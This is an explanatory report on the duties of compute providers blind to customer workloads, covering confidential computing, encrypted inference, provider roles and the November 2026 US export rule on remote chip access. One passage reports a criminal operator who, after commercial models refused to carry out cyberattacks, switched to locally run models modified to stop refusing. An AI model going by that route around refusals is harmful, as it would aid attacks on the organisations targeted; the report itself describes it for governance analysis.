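# The duties of compute providers that cannot see their customers' workloads

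## What does it mean for a compute provider to be blind?

A compute provider is a company that sells access to computing hardware it owns or operates. The best known are cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, but data centre operators that rent out AI chips, the specialised processors used to build and run AI models, are also compute providers. A customer's workload is the code and data it runs on the rented machines. A provider is blind when it cannot read its customer's code, data or outputs. The reason may be technical, contractual or commercial, and all three can apply to the same provider.

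The duties of blind providers are now debated because compute providers look like a good place to enforce rules on AI. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues for using them this way because few companies own enough chips to train the most capable models, each of these companies typically serves several AI developers, and whoever controls a machine can deny access to it. Its precedents include airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding, and banks, which must verify their customers and act against illicit flows of money. The comparison with banks is imperfect because a bank sees the amount, sender and recipient of each payment, while a compute provider can see that its machines are busy but usually little about what they are running.

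### Who sees what along the supply chain

In a hypothetical case, an investment company buys 2,000 AI chips and leases them to a cloud company, which keeps them in a building run by a data centre operator. The cloud company sells a block of the capacity to a reseller, which sells access to its own customers. One of those customers is a model-hosting firm, which loads AI models onto the rented chips and charges people to send requests to the models. Last in the chain is the end user, who types a question into an app.

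Real chains can be nearly this long. *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (Reuters, 2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the chip-rental company CoreWeave would supply capacity to Google's cloud unit, which would resell it to OpenAI to meet demand for services like ChatGPT.

| Party | What it normally sees | What it normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
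| Chip owner | Lease payments, where the chips are | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Data centre operator | Power draw, heat, traffic in and out of the building | The cloud company's customers |
| Cloud company | The reseller's name and billing details, number of chips and hours, power and network load, sometimes how busy each chip is | Code and data in the workload, the reseller's customers |
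| Reseller | The hosting firm's name, payments and order size | Code and data, the end users |
| Model-hosting firm | The model, account details, and normally the requests and answers | What the user does with the answers |
| End user | Their own request and its answer | Whose hardware did the work |

The cloud company's row follows an inventory of provider records that Heim and colleagues drew up from published privacy policies and conversations with providers. The other rows list roughly what each party needs to know to run its business and get paid.

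Names and content sit at different points in this chain. Only the hosting firm ordinarily holds both an account name and the text of the requests. If the end user skips the hosting firm, rents chips directly and loads a model of their own, nobody else in the chain has the content at all. (The hosting firm itself is not a compute provider in Heim and colleagues' sense, since they leave out services that offer only ready-made models.)

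### Three sources of blindness

Cloud companies use software called a hypervisor to divide one physical machine among several customers. On an ordinary rented machine, the hypervisor can read a customer's memory, as Mishra (2026) points out in *Running AI Agents Inside TEEs Without Losing Your Mind*. Strong internal controls hold the provider back. Blindness is therefore contractual by default, meaning that the provider has promised not to look.

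A provider that promises not to look at its customers' content can still learn a good deal about their workloads, as Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli Ministry of Defense show. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians, which Microsoft's terms of service forbid. Microsoft opened a review but did not look at the ministry's content, its president wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). Investigators used the company's own records, including financial statements, internal documents and emails. These showed that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported "elements" of the reporting. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. But the review began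 with a newspaper report, and Smith credited the reporters with sources who had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments.

A provider is technically blind when it is unable to inspect its customers' workloads. One method is confidential computing, which runs workloads inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents even the machine's owner and operator should be unable to read or alter. A rarer method, encrypted inference, relies on cryptography instead of trusted hardware. Demand comes from model owners and data owners who, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI*, fear that an administrator will copy their model or data. Providers can be blind to different degrees. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* warns that vendors and cloud companies routinely overstate the protection,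 claiming that even the infrastructure provider cannot access the data. A provider that claims to be technically blind may still be able to inspect workloads with difficulty, so a regulator would want to check before granting an exemption on that basis.

A compute provider can become commercially blind when it sells through a reseller, and the first thing it loses is the customer's name. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2023), described a clear case, though it involved software licences and related services, not rented chips. Between 2012 and 2019 Microsoft sold through distributors and resellers, and in some sales programmes it never obtained complete or accurate information about the final customers. About $12 million worth of software and services went to sanctioned parties and territories, in 1,339 apparent violations. Resale was one of several causes. Microsoft's screening also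 missed names in Cyrillic and companies at least half owned by sanctioned parties. Microsoft settled for just under $3 million. OFAC found no evidence that US management had known at the time and counted this in Microsoft's favour, but it still concluded that the company had "reason to know".

The cause of a provider's blindness affects what anyone can reasonably demand of it. A provider that is blind by contract wrote or agreed to that contract, and could reserve a right to inspect on suspicion. Looking is possible, so the dispute over a duty to look is about privacy and trade secrets. A technically blind provider cannot obey an order to read a workload that is already running, so any duty must apply before the workload starts, rely on signs visible from outside it, or govern the decision to sell such a service at all. Where resale is the cause, the reseller often has the missing information,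 and the obvious duty is to get it or to stop selling through resellers who will not hand it over.

The cloud company in the example may well be in all three positions. Resolving one does not resolve the others, since the company could not tell from a complete list of the reseller's customers what those customers keep in encrypted memory.

### Training, inference and the misuse at issue

In training, a program works through a large body of data and adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Inference means using the finished model on new inputs, such as a user's question. Heim and colleagues add a design stage before training and an enhancement stage after it, in which developers refine the model on a smaller set of data. For a provider, the practical difference between training and inference is scale. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected frontier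 training to occupy tens of thousands of chips, working steadily with little traffic to the outside world. Inference has no typical size, because the computing it uses grows with the number of copies running and how fast they answer. A single copy of a modest model needs very little.

One form of misuse is training by a party that the rules bar from the hardware. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a strong model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a senior White House official then accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of accessing such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The accusation did not establish what Moonshot had run there, and renting chips abroad was legal at the time. Such customers do not always want the chips for training. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese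 AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, the company mainly sought capacity for inference and also asked about training clusters.

Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

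Another form is running a model for cyberattacks or other crime. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 investigation by the security company Acronis, traced a single operator in Taiwan who used 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries, with confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to carry out attacks, so the operator switched to locally run models that someone had modified to stop them refusing. Those worked less well, partly because the operator lacked computing resources. The case matters to providers even though the attack models ran locally, because rented chips would relieve that shortage. Sometimes the criminal is not the customer, as when attackers take over models that others have left exposed online, which *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’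 expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes.

The remaining form is access by a sanctioned company, regardless of its workload. In the OFAC case, Microsoft had screened and rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a sanctioned Russian oil and gas company. Employees of Microsoft's Russian arm then placed the subsidiary's orders under a pseudonym.

These forms of misuse call for different evidence. A provider can tell from a name alone that a customer is a sanctioned company, and serving one is wrong whatever the workload. To apply the November rule, it needs a name and an amount of computing. A cyberattack is wrong regardless of who commits it, and the provider learns almost nothing from the name of a customer with no record. Blindness to content therefore limits providers most in detecting criminal inference.

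### Four roles, and which of them need sight of content

Heim and colleagues assign compute providers four roles. A securer protects the customer's models and data from theft and attack. A record keeper stores high-level information about which resources each customer used and how much, for use in policy and investigations after an incident. A verifier actively checks customers' identities and whether their activities match what they have declared. An enforcer limits or cuts off access for customers who break the rules.

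A provider can secure its systems and keep records without seeing the content of workloads, and encryption helps with security. It can also do some verification. From records that providers mostly already hold, it can check identity, estimate the amount of computing and probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference. It cannot confirm which data went into a model, or which model is running, without direct access to code or data. This also limits enforcement, because a provider that controls the machines can close an account but must be able to recognise a particular model to block it. Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing might eventually fill these gaps by letting customers prove chosen facts about a workload while keeping the rest hidden. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* expresses a similar hope for inference, where controls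 on how a model runs might prevent misuse without anyone reading users' chats.

Their scheme was designed for frontier developers, a small group of very large customers, and works less well for small ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the companies that host training also serve inference, so identity checks and record keeping could in principle extend to inference. It concludes from the literature it reviews that governance through such intermediaries is necessary but insufficient, partly because capable models with downloadable weights can run in many places besides a few large clouds. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that misuse such as searching for software vulnerabilities would use enough computing for a cloud provider to notice. The case of the operator Acronis traced, who worked on constrained local hardware, is consistent with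 that doubt.

### Duties to know, watch, act and report

A provider's role is what it is able to do, while a duty is something it must or ought to do. Discussions of provider responsibility often treat several duties as one.

- A duty to know requires the provider to find out who the customer is before selling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the usual contents: who ultimately owns the customer, who its key people are, and what it says it will do.
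- A duty to watch continues through the rental and requires attention to what the machines are doing.
- A duty to act means refusing, limiting or ending service.
- A duty to report means telling an authority. Heim and colleagues keep this apart from their four roles, because in many cases they would have providers hold records and release them only under existing legal powers. Proactive reports might suit large training runs.

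Blindness weakens some of these duties more than others. Encryption hardly affects the duty to know the customer, but resale can make it impossible to fulfil. A provider with a duty to watch can monitor only outside signs, such as power draw and chip-hours. The duty to act is weakened less than one might expect, because the provider can be alerted by the police, a regulator or, as Microsoft was, a newspaper. A blind provider can report only the information it has, so a regulator should not take a lack of reports as a sign that nothing happened.

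Some of these duties are legal and others are voluntary ethical commitments. Sanctions law is binding, and the OFAC settlement shows that a company can pay under it without proof that its management knew. Microsoft's response to the surveillance reports was largely voluntary. It based its decision on its own terms of service, and its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* places the episode within a human rights programme that follows the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding law. An ethical duty can cover conduct that no statute does, but it binds only the company that accepts it. Microsoft says press reports at the time indicated that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

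## How is a workload hidden, and what can the provider still see?

Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks. But while a program runs, an ordinary computer keeps its data in memory in readable form, and whoever controls the machine can copy it. Confidential computing prevents this by processing the readable data inside a hardware-protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Encrypted inference works on the data without ever decrypting it on the machine, but it is far slower, so providers of large AI workloads will encounter confidential computing instead.

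### One question, step by step

Suppose the model-hosting firm in the earlier example rents a machine with eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip, and a user sends the firm's model a question. The firm's software runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the cloud company's hypervisor creates and runs on the physical one. A confidential virtual machine is a virtual machine protected by hardware. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how this works on two generations of NVIDIA chips, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Blackwell (which includes the B200).

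1. The cloud company switches the GPUs into confidential mode and resets them. Each GPU wipes its memory and raises a hardware firewall against the rest of the machine.
2. The main processor, made by Intel or AMD, gives the virtual machine its own key and encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to its private memory. The hypervisor never holds the key. It can still start and stop the virtual machine, but if it reads that memory it gets ciphertext, meaning scrambled data.
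3. Software inside the virtual machine checks that the GPUs are genuine and correctly configured (this check is attestation) and agrees on secret keys with them.
4. The processor stops the GPUs, like any other outside device, from reading the virtual machine's private memory. So the driver, the software that controls a GPU, encrypts the model and the user's question and leaves them in a shared stretch of memory called a bounce buffer. The cloud company can open the bounce buffer but finds only ciphertext there. Each message carries a tag that exposes tampering, and a running count makes a replayed message fail.
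5. The GPU copies the ciphertext in, decrypts it behind the firewall and computes the answer on readable data.
6. The answer returns by the same route, and the firm's software encrypts it again before sending it to the user.

According to NVIDIA's introduction to the H100, the cloud provider must take the first step in turning on confidential mode, so a customer who rents a virtual machine cannot turn it on alone. A provider that cannot see a workload because of this mode has therefore chosen to sell a service that hides it.

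The provider can also end the job by cutting the virtual machine's network connection or the GPU's electricity. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the design does not try to prevent either. But a provider that ends a criminal service this way cannot preserve the contents of memory as evidence, because the hardware destroys the keys when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

NVIDIA does not encrypt the GPU's own memory, which sits in the same package as the processor cores, and relies on the firewall to protect it. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested that firewall on H100s from the position of a hostile host. Their program made about 4.2 million reads, covering the whole window through which a host normally controls the chip. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value. In confidential mode only 0.02% did, or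 1,042 fields, and the team called on NVIDIA to explain what those fields are for. They also found that some of the bookkeeping sent with encrypted commands stays readable, and that large transfers take measurably longer than small ones. These leaks reveal something about the timing of a job, but they did not give the team the customer's data. The test was limited because much of the design is proprietary and the team had to guess at parts of it.

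Researchers have broken the hardware protection of trusted execution environments in other work, so "cannot read" always means that the provider cannot read the workload without attacking its own machines.

The protection also covers only what is inside the environment. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, point out that customers using Intel's confidential virtual machines must protect the file system themselves, for example by encrypting the whole disk. If they don't, the provider can read the files in its storage.

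### Switching off the performance counters

A GPU contains counters that record what its circuits are doing while a program runs. Developers use them to find out why a program is slow. They would also help a provider tell different kinds of workload apart without reading them.

In confidential mode, NVIDIA disables all of the chip's performance counters because someone with access to them could infer what the chip is doing. Security engineers call learning a secret from indirect signs like these a side-channel attack. A regulator might want a provider to make much the same inferences in order to monitor workloads. A separate developer mode turns the counters back on, but a customer with secrets to protect has no reason to run its real work there.

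Confidential mode also limits remote management. Large data centres put a small second computer in each server so that technicians can inspect and repair the server remotely. Technicians can normally use this computer to read a GPU's temperature, firmware and performance counters. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential mode blocks every remote management path to customer data and leaves only anonymous information about the card's health.

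A provider can still measure the electricity going into a rack, and confidential mode barely changes that reading. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report that a B200 serving a 120-billion-parameter model to 32 simultaneous users drew 672 watts with protection on and 686 watts with it off. How much power draw reveals about the kind of work is a separate question. Asad and Grunseid also recorded how busy each GPU was, but they controlled both the virtual machine and its host, so their figures do not establish that a provider could get the same readings from outside the virtual machine.

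### Calculating with hidden numbers

Encrypted inference usually relies on fully homomorphic encryption, a family of methods that let a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

A user chooses a secret key, 1,009. To hide a single digit, the user adds a random multiple of 10 and then a random multiple of the key:

- 2 becomes 2 + 10 + (7 × 1,009) = 7,075
- 3 becomes 3 + 20 + (5 × 1,009) = 5,068

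The provider receives 7,075 and 5,068 and adds them to get 12,143, without knowing what the numbers represent. The user divides the result by 1,009, gets a remainder of 35 and takes the last digit, 5, which is 2 + 3. Multiplication also works. The provider computes 7,075 × 5,068 = 35,856,100, the user's remainder is 276, and the last digit is 6, which is 2 × 3.

The random tens, called noise, make the key harder to work out, but they grow with each operation. Apart from the multiples of the key, the provider multiplied 12 by 23, which gave the remainder of 276. If it then multiplies the result by a hidden 1 with a noise of 10, the 276 becomes 276 × 11 = 3,036. That is larger than the key, so dividing by the key now leaves a remainder of 9, and the user reads 9 instead of 6.

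Real schemes use far larger numbers than a four-digit key, which anyone could guess, and have a different structure. They face the same problem with noise and deal with it by bootstrapping, a slow procedure that refreshes a ciphertext so that calculation can continue. In *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, needed 5,890 bootstraps to read a prompt of 128 tokens (the word fragments that language models work with). The scheme also offers only addition, multiplication and the shifting of numbers within a list, so everything else a language model does has to be approximated using those operations. Prepared for encrypted use, the model's weights would have filled 112 terabytes, which the team's compression reduced to just under one.

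Progress has nonetheless been quick. A 2025 system called THOR took 602 seconds on one A100, an older NVIDIA chip, to run BERT-Base, a small model that classifies text. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran THOR's method on the same type of chip in 24.6 seconds. A chatbot must also write an answer one token at a time after reading the prompt, and *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) addresses that step.

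| Source | Encrypted task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 8 B200s | 8.8 s |
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base | 8 H100s | 4.9 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 1 B200 | 241 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 8 B200s | 43 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 8 H100s | 25.3 s |
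| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B writes one token | 1 A100 | about 97 s |

Yu and colleagues estimated the last figure from measurements of the model's parts. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take more than five hours. Jayashankar and colleagues give a time of 0.02 seconds for one B200 to read the 128-token prompt without encryption. Their encrypted run took 43 seconds on eight B200s, roughly 17,000 times as much chip time.

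They suggest uses where a minute's delay doesn't matter, such as a hospital running a disease-prediction model on genetic data or a law firm searching a client's documents. That seems fair, but these systems are too slow for a chatbot, let alone for training a large model, which none of them attempts.

Homomorphic encryption also hides less than its reputation suggests. In Jayashankar and colleagues' design, the user's question and everything computed from it stay encrypted, but the server holds the model unencrypted. The design does not conceal the size of the input, the number of tokens generated or the identity of the model. If a hosting firm runs such a service on ordinary rented machines, the cloud company could technically find out exactly which model is running, but not what anyone asks. This hides much less from the cloud company than a confidential virtual machine does, and it takes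 vastly more computation.

Misuse by end users is harder to detect because only the user has the key, so the hosting firm cannot see the workload either. The firm could run a safety filter on the encrypted question, but the filter's result would also be encrypted. The firm might be able to blank the answer when the filter flags a question, but it would not know this had happened and would have nothing to report.

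### Splitting a secret between companies

Multiparty computation divides each secret number among several computers so that none of them can reconstruct it alone. To add 6 and 5, a user might split 6 into 40 and −34, split 5 into −12 and 17, and send the first number of each pair to one company and the second to another. The first company adds its two numbers and gets 28, and the second gets −17. The user adds these results to get 11, while each company has seen only numbers that look random.

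The companies can do addition without exchanging messages, but they must exchange them for multiplication, and a language model does an immense amount of it. Yu and colleagues list the drawbacks as extra computing for the client and either heavy communication or a third party that everyone trusts not to collude. Many systems combine this method with homomorphic encryption. Jayashankar and colleagues report that one of these, BOLT, took 91 seconds to run BERT-Base even on a fast local network, while their own system, which uses only homomorphic encryption, took 8.8 seconds.

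The promise not to collude would matter to an investigator. If two providers each hold half of a secret, a court order against one yields only random numbers, but the two halves together yield the data. If the user keeps one half at home, an investigator cannot get both halves from providers.

### What confidential mode costs

Chrapek and colleagues concluded in 2025 that hardware-based trusted execution environments (TEEs) were the only viable method for protecting language-model inference. Newer cryptographic systems have narrowed the gap, but TEEs are still the only viable method for large workloads, because they add a few per cent to the computing resources needed, while cryptography multiplies them by thousands.

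The lowest figures come from Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market. They ran the same models on the same eight-B200 machine with protection on and off, changing nothing else. With good settings, protection reduced inference throughput (tokens produced per second) by about 1 to 3%. A 229-billion-parameter model, for example, lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight.

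On H100s in 2025, Chrapek and colleagues measured losses of 4 to 8%, which shrank as inputs grew longer and the GPU handled more requests at once. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a good deal more. On a single H100 in Google's cloud, a 7-billion-parameter model lost 15% of its total throughput and a 30-billion-parameter model lost 17.5%. (Their own percentages, 17.7 and 21.1, express the same gaps relative to the slower, confidential run.)

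Software probably explains much of this spread, though nobody has tested the three set-ups side by side. Asad and Grunseid traced the overhead to the points where data cross a protected boundary. Each command to the GPU took at least 12 microseconds longer, and links between GPUs lost 10 to 18% of their capacity, but the calculations themselves ran at almost full speed. With the standard version of one popular serving program, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 34 to 39% because the GPU stood idle while each new token was copied out. A patched version ran a larger model with a typical loss of about 1%. Longer answers also reduced the loss, from about 14% at 256 tokens per answer to about 1% at 2,048 tokens for the 229-billion-parameter model.

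A vendor has an interest in reporting low numbers, and these come from one machine, but Asad and Grunseid published the bad results along with the good ones and gave the settings behind each. A skilled operator can probably reach 1 to 3%, while a customer who tunes nothing should plan for something closer to the 15 to 25% extra capacity that Wang and colleagues advise reserving. Even that is a modest added cost for anyone with a serious reason to hide, so regulators should not expect cost to keep confidential computing rare.

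The overhead is higher for training because the chips exchange data constantly. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 to 13% on eight B200s, and 24% in one lower-precision set-up. The evidence covers no more than eight chips. A confidential virtual machine on Hopper or Blackwell holds at most eight GPUs, so a bigger job has to link multiple virtual machines over a network. Confidential mode blocks the direct path between the network card and the GPU's memory, so data must go through the main processors and their slower encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead from this detour. A new hardware standard could remove the detour, but their platform did not yet support it.

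Inference is easy to split across many separate eight-GPU machines, so a customer could hide a very large inference service today with little overhead. The customer could also hide the training of a mid-sized model on one machine. No published measurement here shows whether anyone can hide a frontier training run across tens of thousands of these chips without severely impairing it.

### What stays visible

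The table below shows what the cloud company that owns and runs the machines can see. "Readable" means that the company could read the item, although its contract normally forbids this. The columns for encrypted inference and multiparty computation apply to ordinary machines, though a customer could also run either inside a confidential virtual machine. The resale column applies when the reseller's customers use no further protection.

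| | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine | Encrypted inference | Multiparty computation | Sale through a reseller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Customer's | Customer's | Customer's | Customer's | Reseller's only |
| Payment | Customer's | Customer's | Customer's | Customer's, for this provider's part | Reseller's only |
| Chip count | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible for this provider's part | Total visible, split among customers often not |
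| Hours | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible for this provider's part | Total visible, split among customers often not |
| Network volume | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible, and inflated by the method | Visible per machine, without a customer's name |
| Power | Visible, often chip by chip | Visible at the meter | Visible | Visible | Visible per machine, without a customer's name |
| Code | Readable | Hidden | Readable, including the model | Program readable, model sometimes split | Readable |
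| Data | Readable | Hidden | Users' questions and answers hidden | Random-looking shares only | Readable |

A provider that sells confidential machines directly to customers still has almost everything it needs to apply the November 2026 export rule. A provider that sells ordinary machines through a reseller could technically inspect the workloads but does not know whose they are.

When a reseller offers confidential machines, the cloud company supplying it can neither identify the end customers nor inspect their workloads. The cloud company sees only one corporate customer, a total number of chips and a set of meter readings, so it cannot tell whether a hospital or a sanctioned firm is using a given rack.

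Encrypted inference also distorts the usage data a provider can still see. It uses thousands of times more chip time per answer than ordinary inference, so a small service can look like a large one. Unless the provider knows which technique a customer is using, chip-hours are a poor guide to how much useful work the customer is getting.

### Who wrote the software inside?

A protected environment hides what happens inside it, but whoever wrote the software running there knows what that software can do.

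In a tenant-written environment, the customer who rents the machine (the tenant) supplies the operating system, the program and the model. The provider can be confident that the hardware is working but knows nothing about what is running on it. In an operator-written environment, the company that runs a service (the operator) writes the software, and its users only send data. The operator cannot read a user's question, but it knows which model will answer it. It can also build rules into the software, such as a cap on requests per account or a filter that refuses requests for help with a cyberattack. The filter processes readable text inside the environment, without any person seeing it.

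Suppose the hosting firm runs its service on a confidential virtual machine, set up so that even its own staff cannot read the questions. The environment is then operator-written for the firm's users but tenant-written for the cloud company, because the hosting firm is the cloud company's tenant. The hosting firm still has the account names, but only the user has the text of the requests. Any remaining control over misuse depends on the filters the hosting firm chose to write, and the cloud company cannot see for itself whether any exist.

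A provider that cannot read a confidential virtual machine still controls how it is set up. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, note that a provider may insist on a small, pre-approved set of software and block the rest. Their system, Talaria, depends on such a restriction. It splits a language model so that the steps that need the provider's secret weights run on the provider's ordinary GPUs, and the steps that touch the user's readable text run in a confidential virtual machine that the user controls. Software in the virtual machine masks numbers by adding random values before sending them out, then removes the effect of those values when the results return. In tests, an attacker who watched the traffic could reconstruct 1.34% of the user's tokens on average, compared with over 97.5% without the masking.

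Huang and colleagues restrict the software so that users can't copy the provider's model. A provider could also use such restrictions for other purposes, for example by hosting confidential workloads only if they run programs it has examined. This would suit a service whose software seldom changes, but it would work poorly for AI developers, who constantly rewrite their training code and want to keep it secret.

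## What must providers find out under US export rules?

For years, renting out a computer did not count as an export under US law. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly reasoned that a company exported nothing by letting foreigners use a program on its US server, provided they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

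Export law therefore gave a compute provider little reason to ask who was renting its machines. This gap became more noticeable once exporting the chips themselves required a licence. According to Quartz (2026), BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 that since November 2023 they have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States to a company headquartered in China or to its subsidiaries. A Chinese developer's Malaysian subsidiary could still rent these chips from a nearby data centre without a licence.

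BIS had tried to narrow the gap with a policy statement in May 2025. It warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a foreign data centre would train AI models for companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries, and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That test depended on the model's purpose, which a provider that cannot see its customers' workloads can hardly discover. The November 2026 rule depends mainly on a name and an amount of computing.

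### What triggers the licence requirement

The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 2026), is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the agency is still taking comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. BIS published the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026). Both documents use "Super Intelligence", or SI, where almost everyone else writes "artificial intelligence". The term comes from an executive order and changes nothing of substance. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip such as the H100, even if the model running on it isn't superintelligent.

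The rule applies to the chips and does not make renting out computing power an export. A company needs a licence to export the chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, if it has "knowledge" that they will serve a data centre that gives certain companies "direct or indirect" access to a significant volume of computing power. These are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country in Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule materially narrows the 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it.

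Suppose the 2,000 chips in the earlier supply chain are H100s in Finland. The model-hosting firm at the end of the chain rents 800 of them, and it is a Dutch company with a parent in Shanghai.

1. The firm's Dutch registration does not take it outside the rule, because its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.
2. The firm rents from a reseller, and the cloud company has never dealt with it. Indirect access counts, so the reseller in the middle makes no difference.
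3. The limit is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance in US export rules. Eight hundred H100s come to about 12.7 million.
4. If the company that shipped the chips to Finland knew of this arrangement at the time, it needed a licence.
5. If the arrangement came later, the duty moves down the chain. The chips' owner, the data centre's operator or whichever other party makes the transfer must get a licence before the new use begins.

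The fifth step matters most to providers. In export law, an in-country transfer includes a change in an item's use or user, even if the item doesn't move. Morrison Foerster adds that the duty applies even if the company now holding the chips took no part in the original sale. So a provider that bought its chips lawfully still has to reconsider its duty with each large new customer.

BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so a provider cannot predict whether it will grant one. The rule covers complete servers as well as bare chips, and companies cannot use the usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled US parts.

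The licence test does not cover every customer a regulator might worry about. For example, it would not cover a company founded by Chinese citizens if its head office and ultimate parent were in Singapore. But BIS also requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. A provider therefore has to look for a 20% shareholder in Shanghai, even though that shareholder alone would not create a need for a licence.

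The scope of "direct or indirect" is uncertain. A Chinese company that rents chips through a reseller clearly gets indirect access to computing power. A Chinese company that buys answers from a model that another firm hosts also benefits from the chips, and on a broad reading that firm is providing computing power "for" it. On that reading, a cloud company would need to know about its customer's customers even when nobody has resold capacity. Industry commenters will probably raise this with BIS.

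Location leaves a further gap. The rule needs an export, a re-export or a transfer abroad, and its summary describes controls on overseas data centres. Chips that never leave the United States appear to fall outside it, whoever rents them. (A separate proposed rule would require US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers.)

### Services that were already running

Some data centres were already supplying significant computing power to these companies when BIS published the rule. They have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Losing access to the next generation of chips could harm a growing data centre company more than a fine would.

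The deadline may be easy to meet for a provider that sells directly to customers, since it can check its own accounts. A provider that sells through resellers must first persuade each of them to share their customers' names and ownership details, and a reseller may regard its customer list as its most valuable secret.

Earlier deals may also carry legal risk. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS used the rule to make "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served such companies remotely. A provider that relied on the 2009 opinion has a reasonable defence, because BIS had published and repeated that position. It would still be unwise to destroy records of who rented what.

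The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. The licence requirement depends on the destination, so it applies to a provider in Malaysia even if all its customers are local hospitals. It responds to concerns about smuggling as well as renting. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells the tracking data behind the estimate.

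### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP?

The technical notes to the export-control entry for advanced chips define TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because chip makers count each step as two operations. One can therefore take the operations per second from a chip's data sheet and multiply by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Data sheets often advertise a doubled speed that applies only when many of the numbers are zero (sparsity), and the formula excludes that doubling.

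An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758.3 chips

A provider can therefore supply 758 H100s without exceeding the limit. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, its highest score counts. This affects the newest Blackwell chips, which NVIDIA designed to be especially fast on 4-bit numbers.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Most chips within the limit |
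|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 | 333 |
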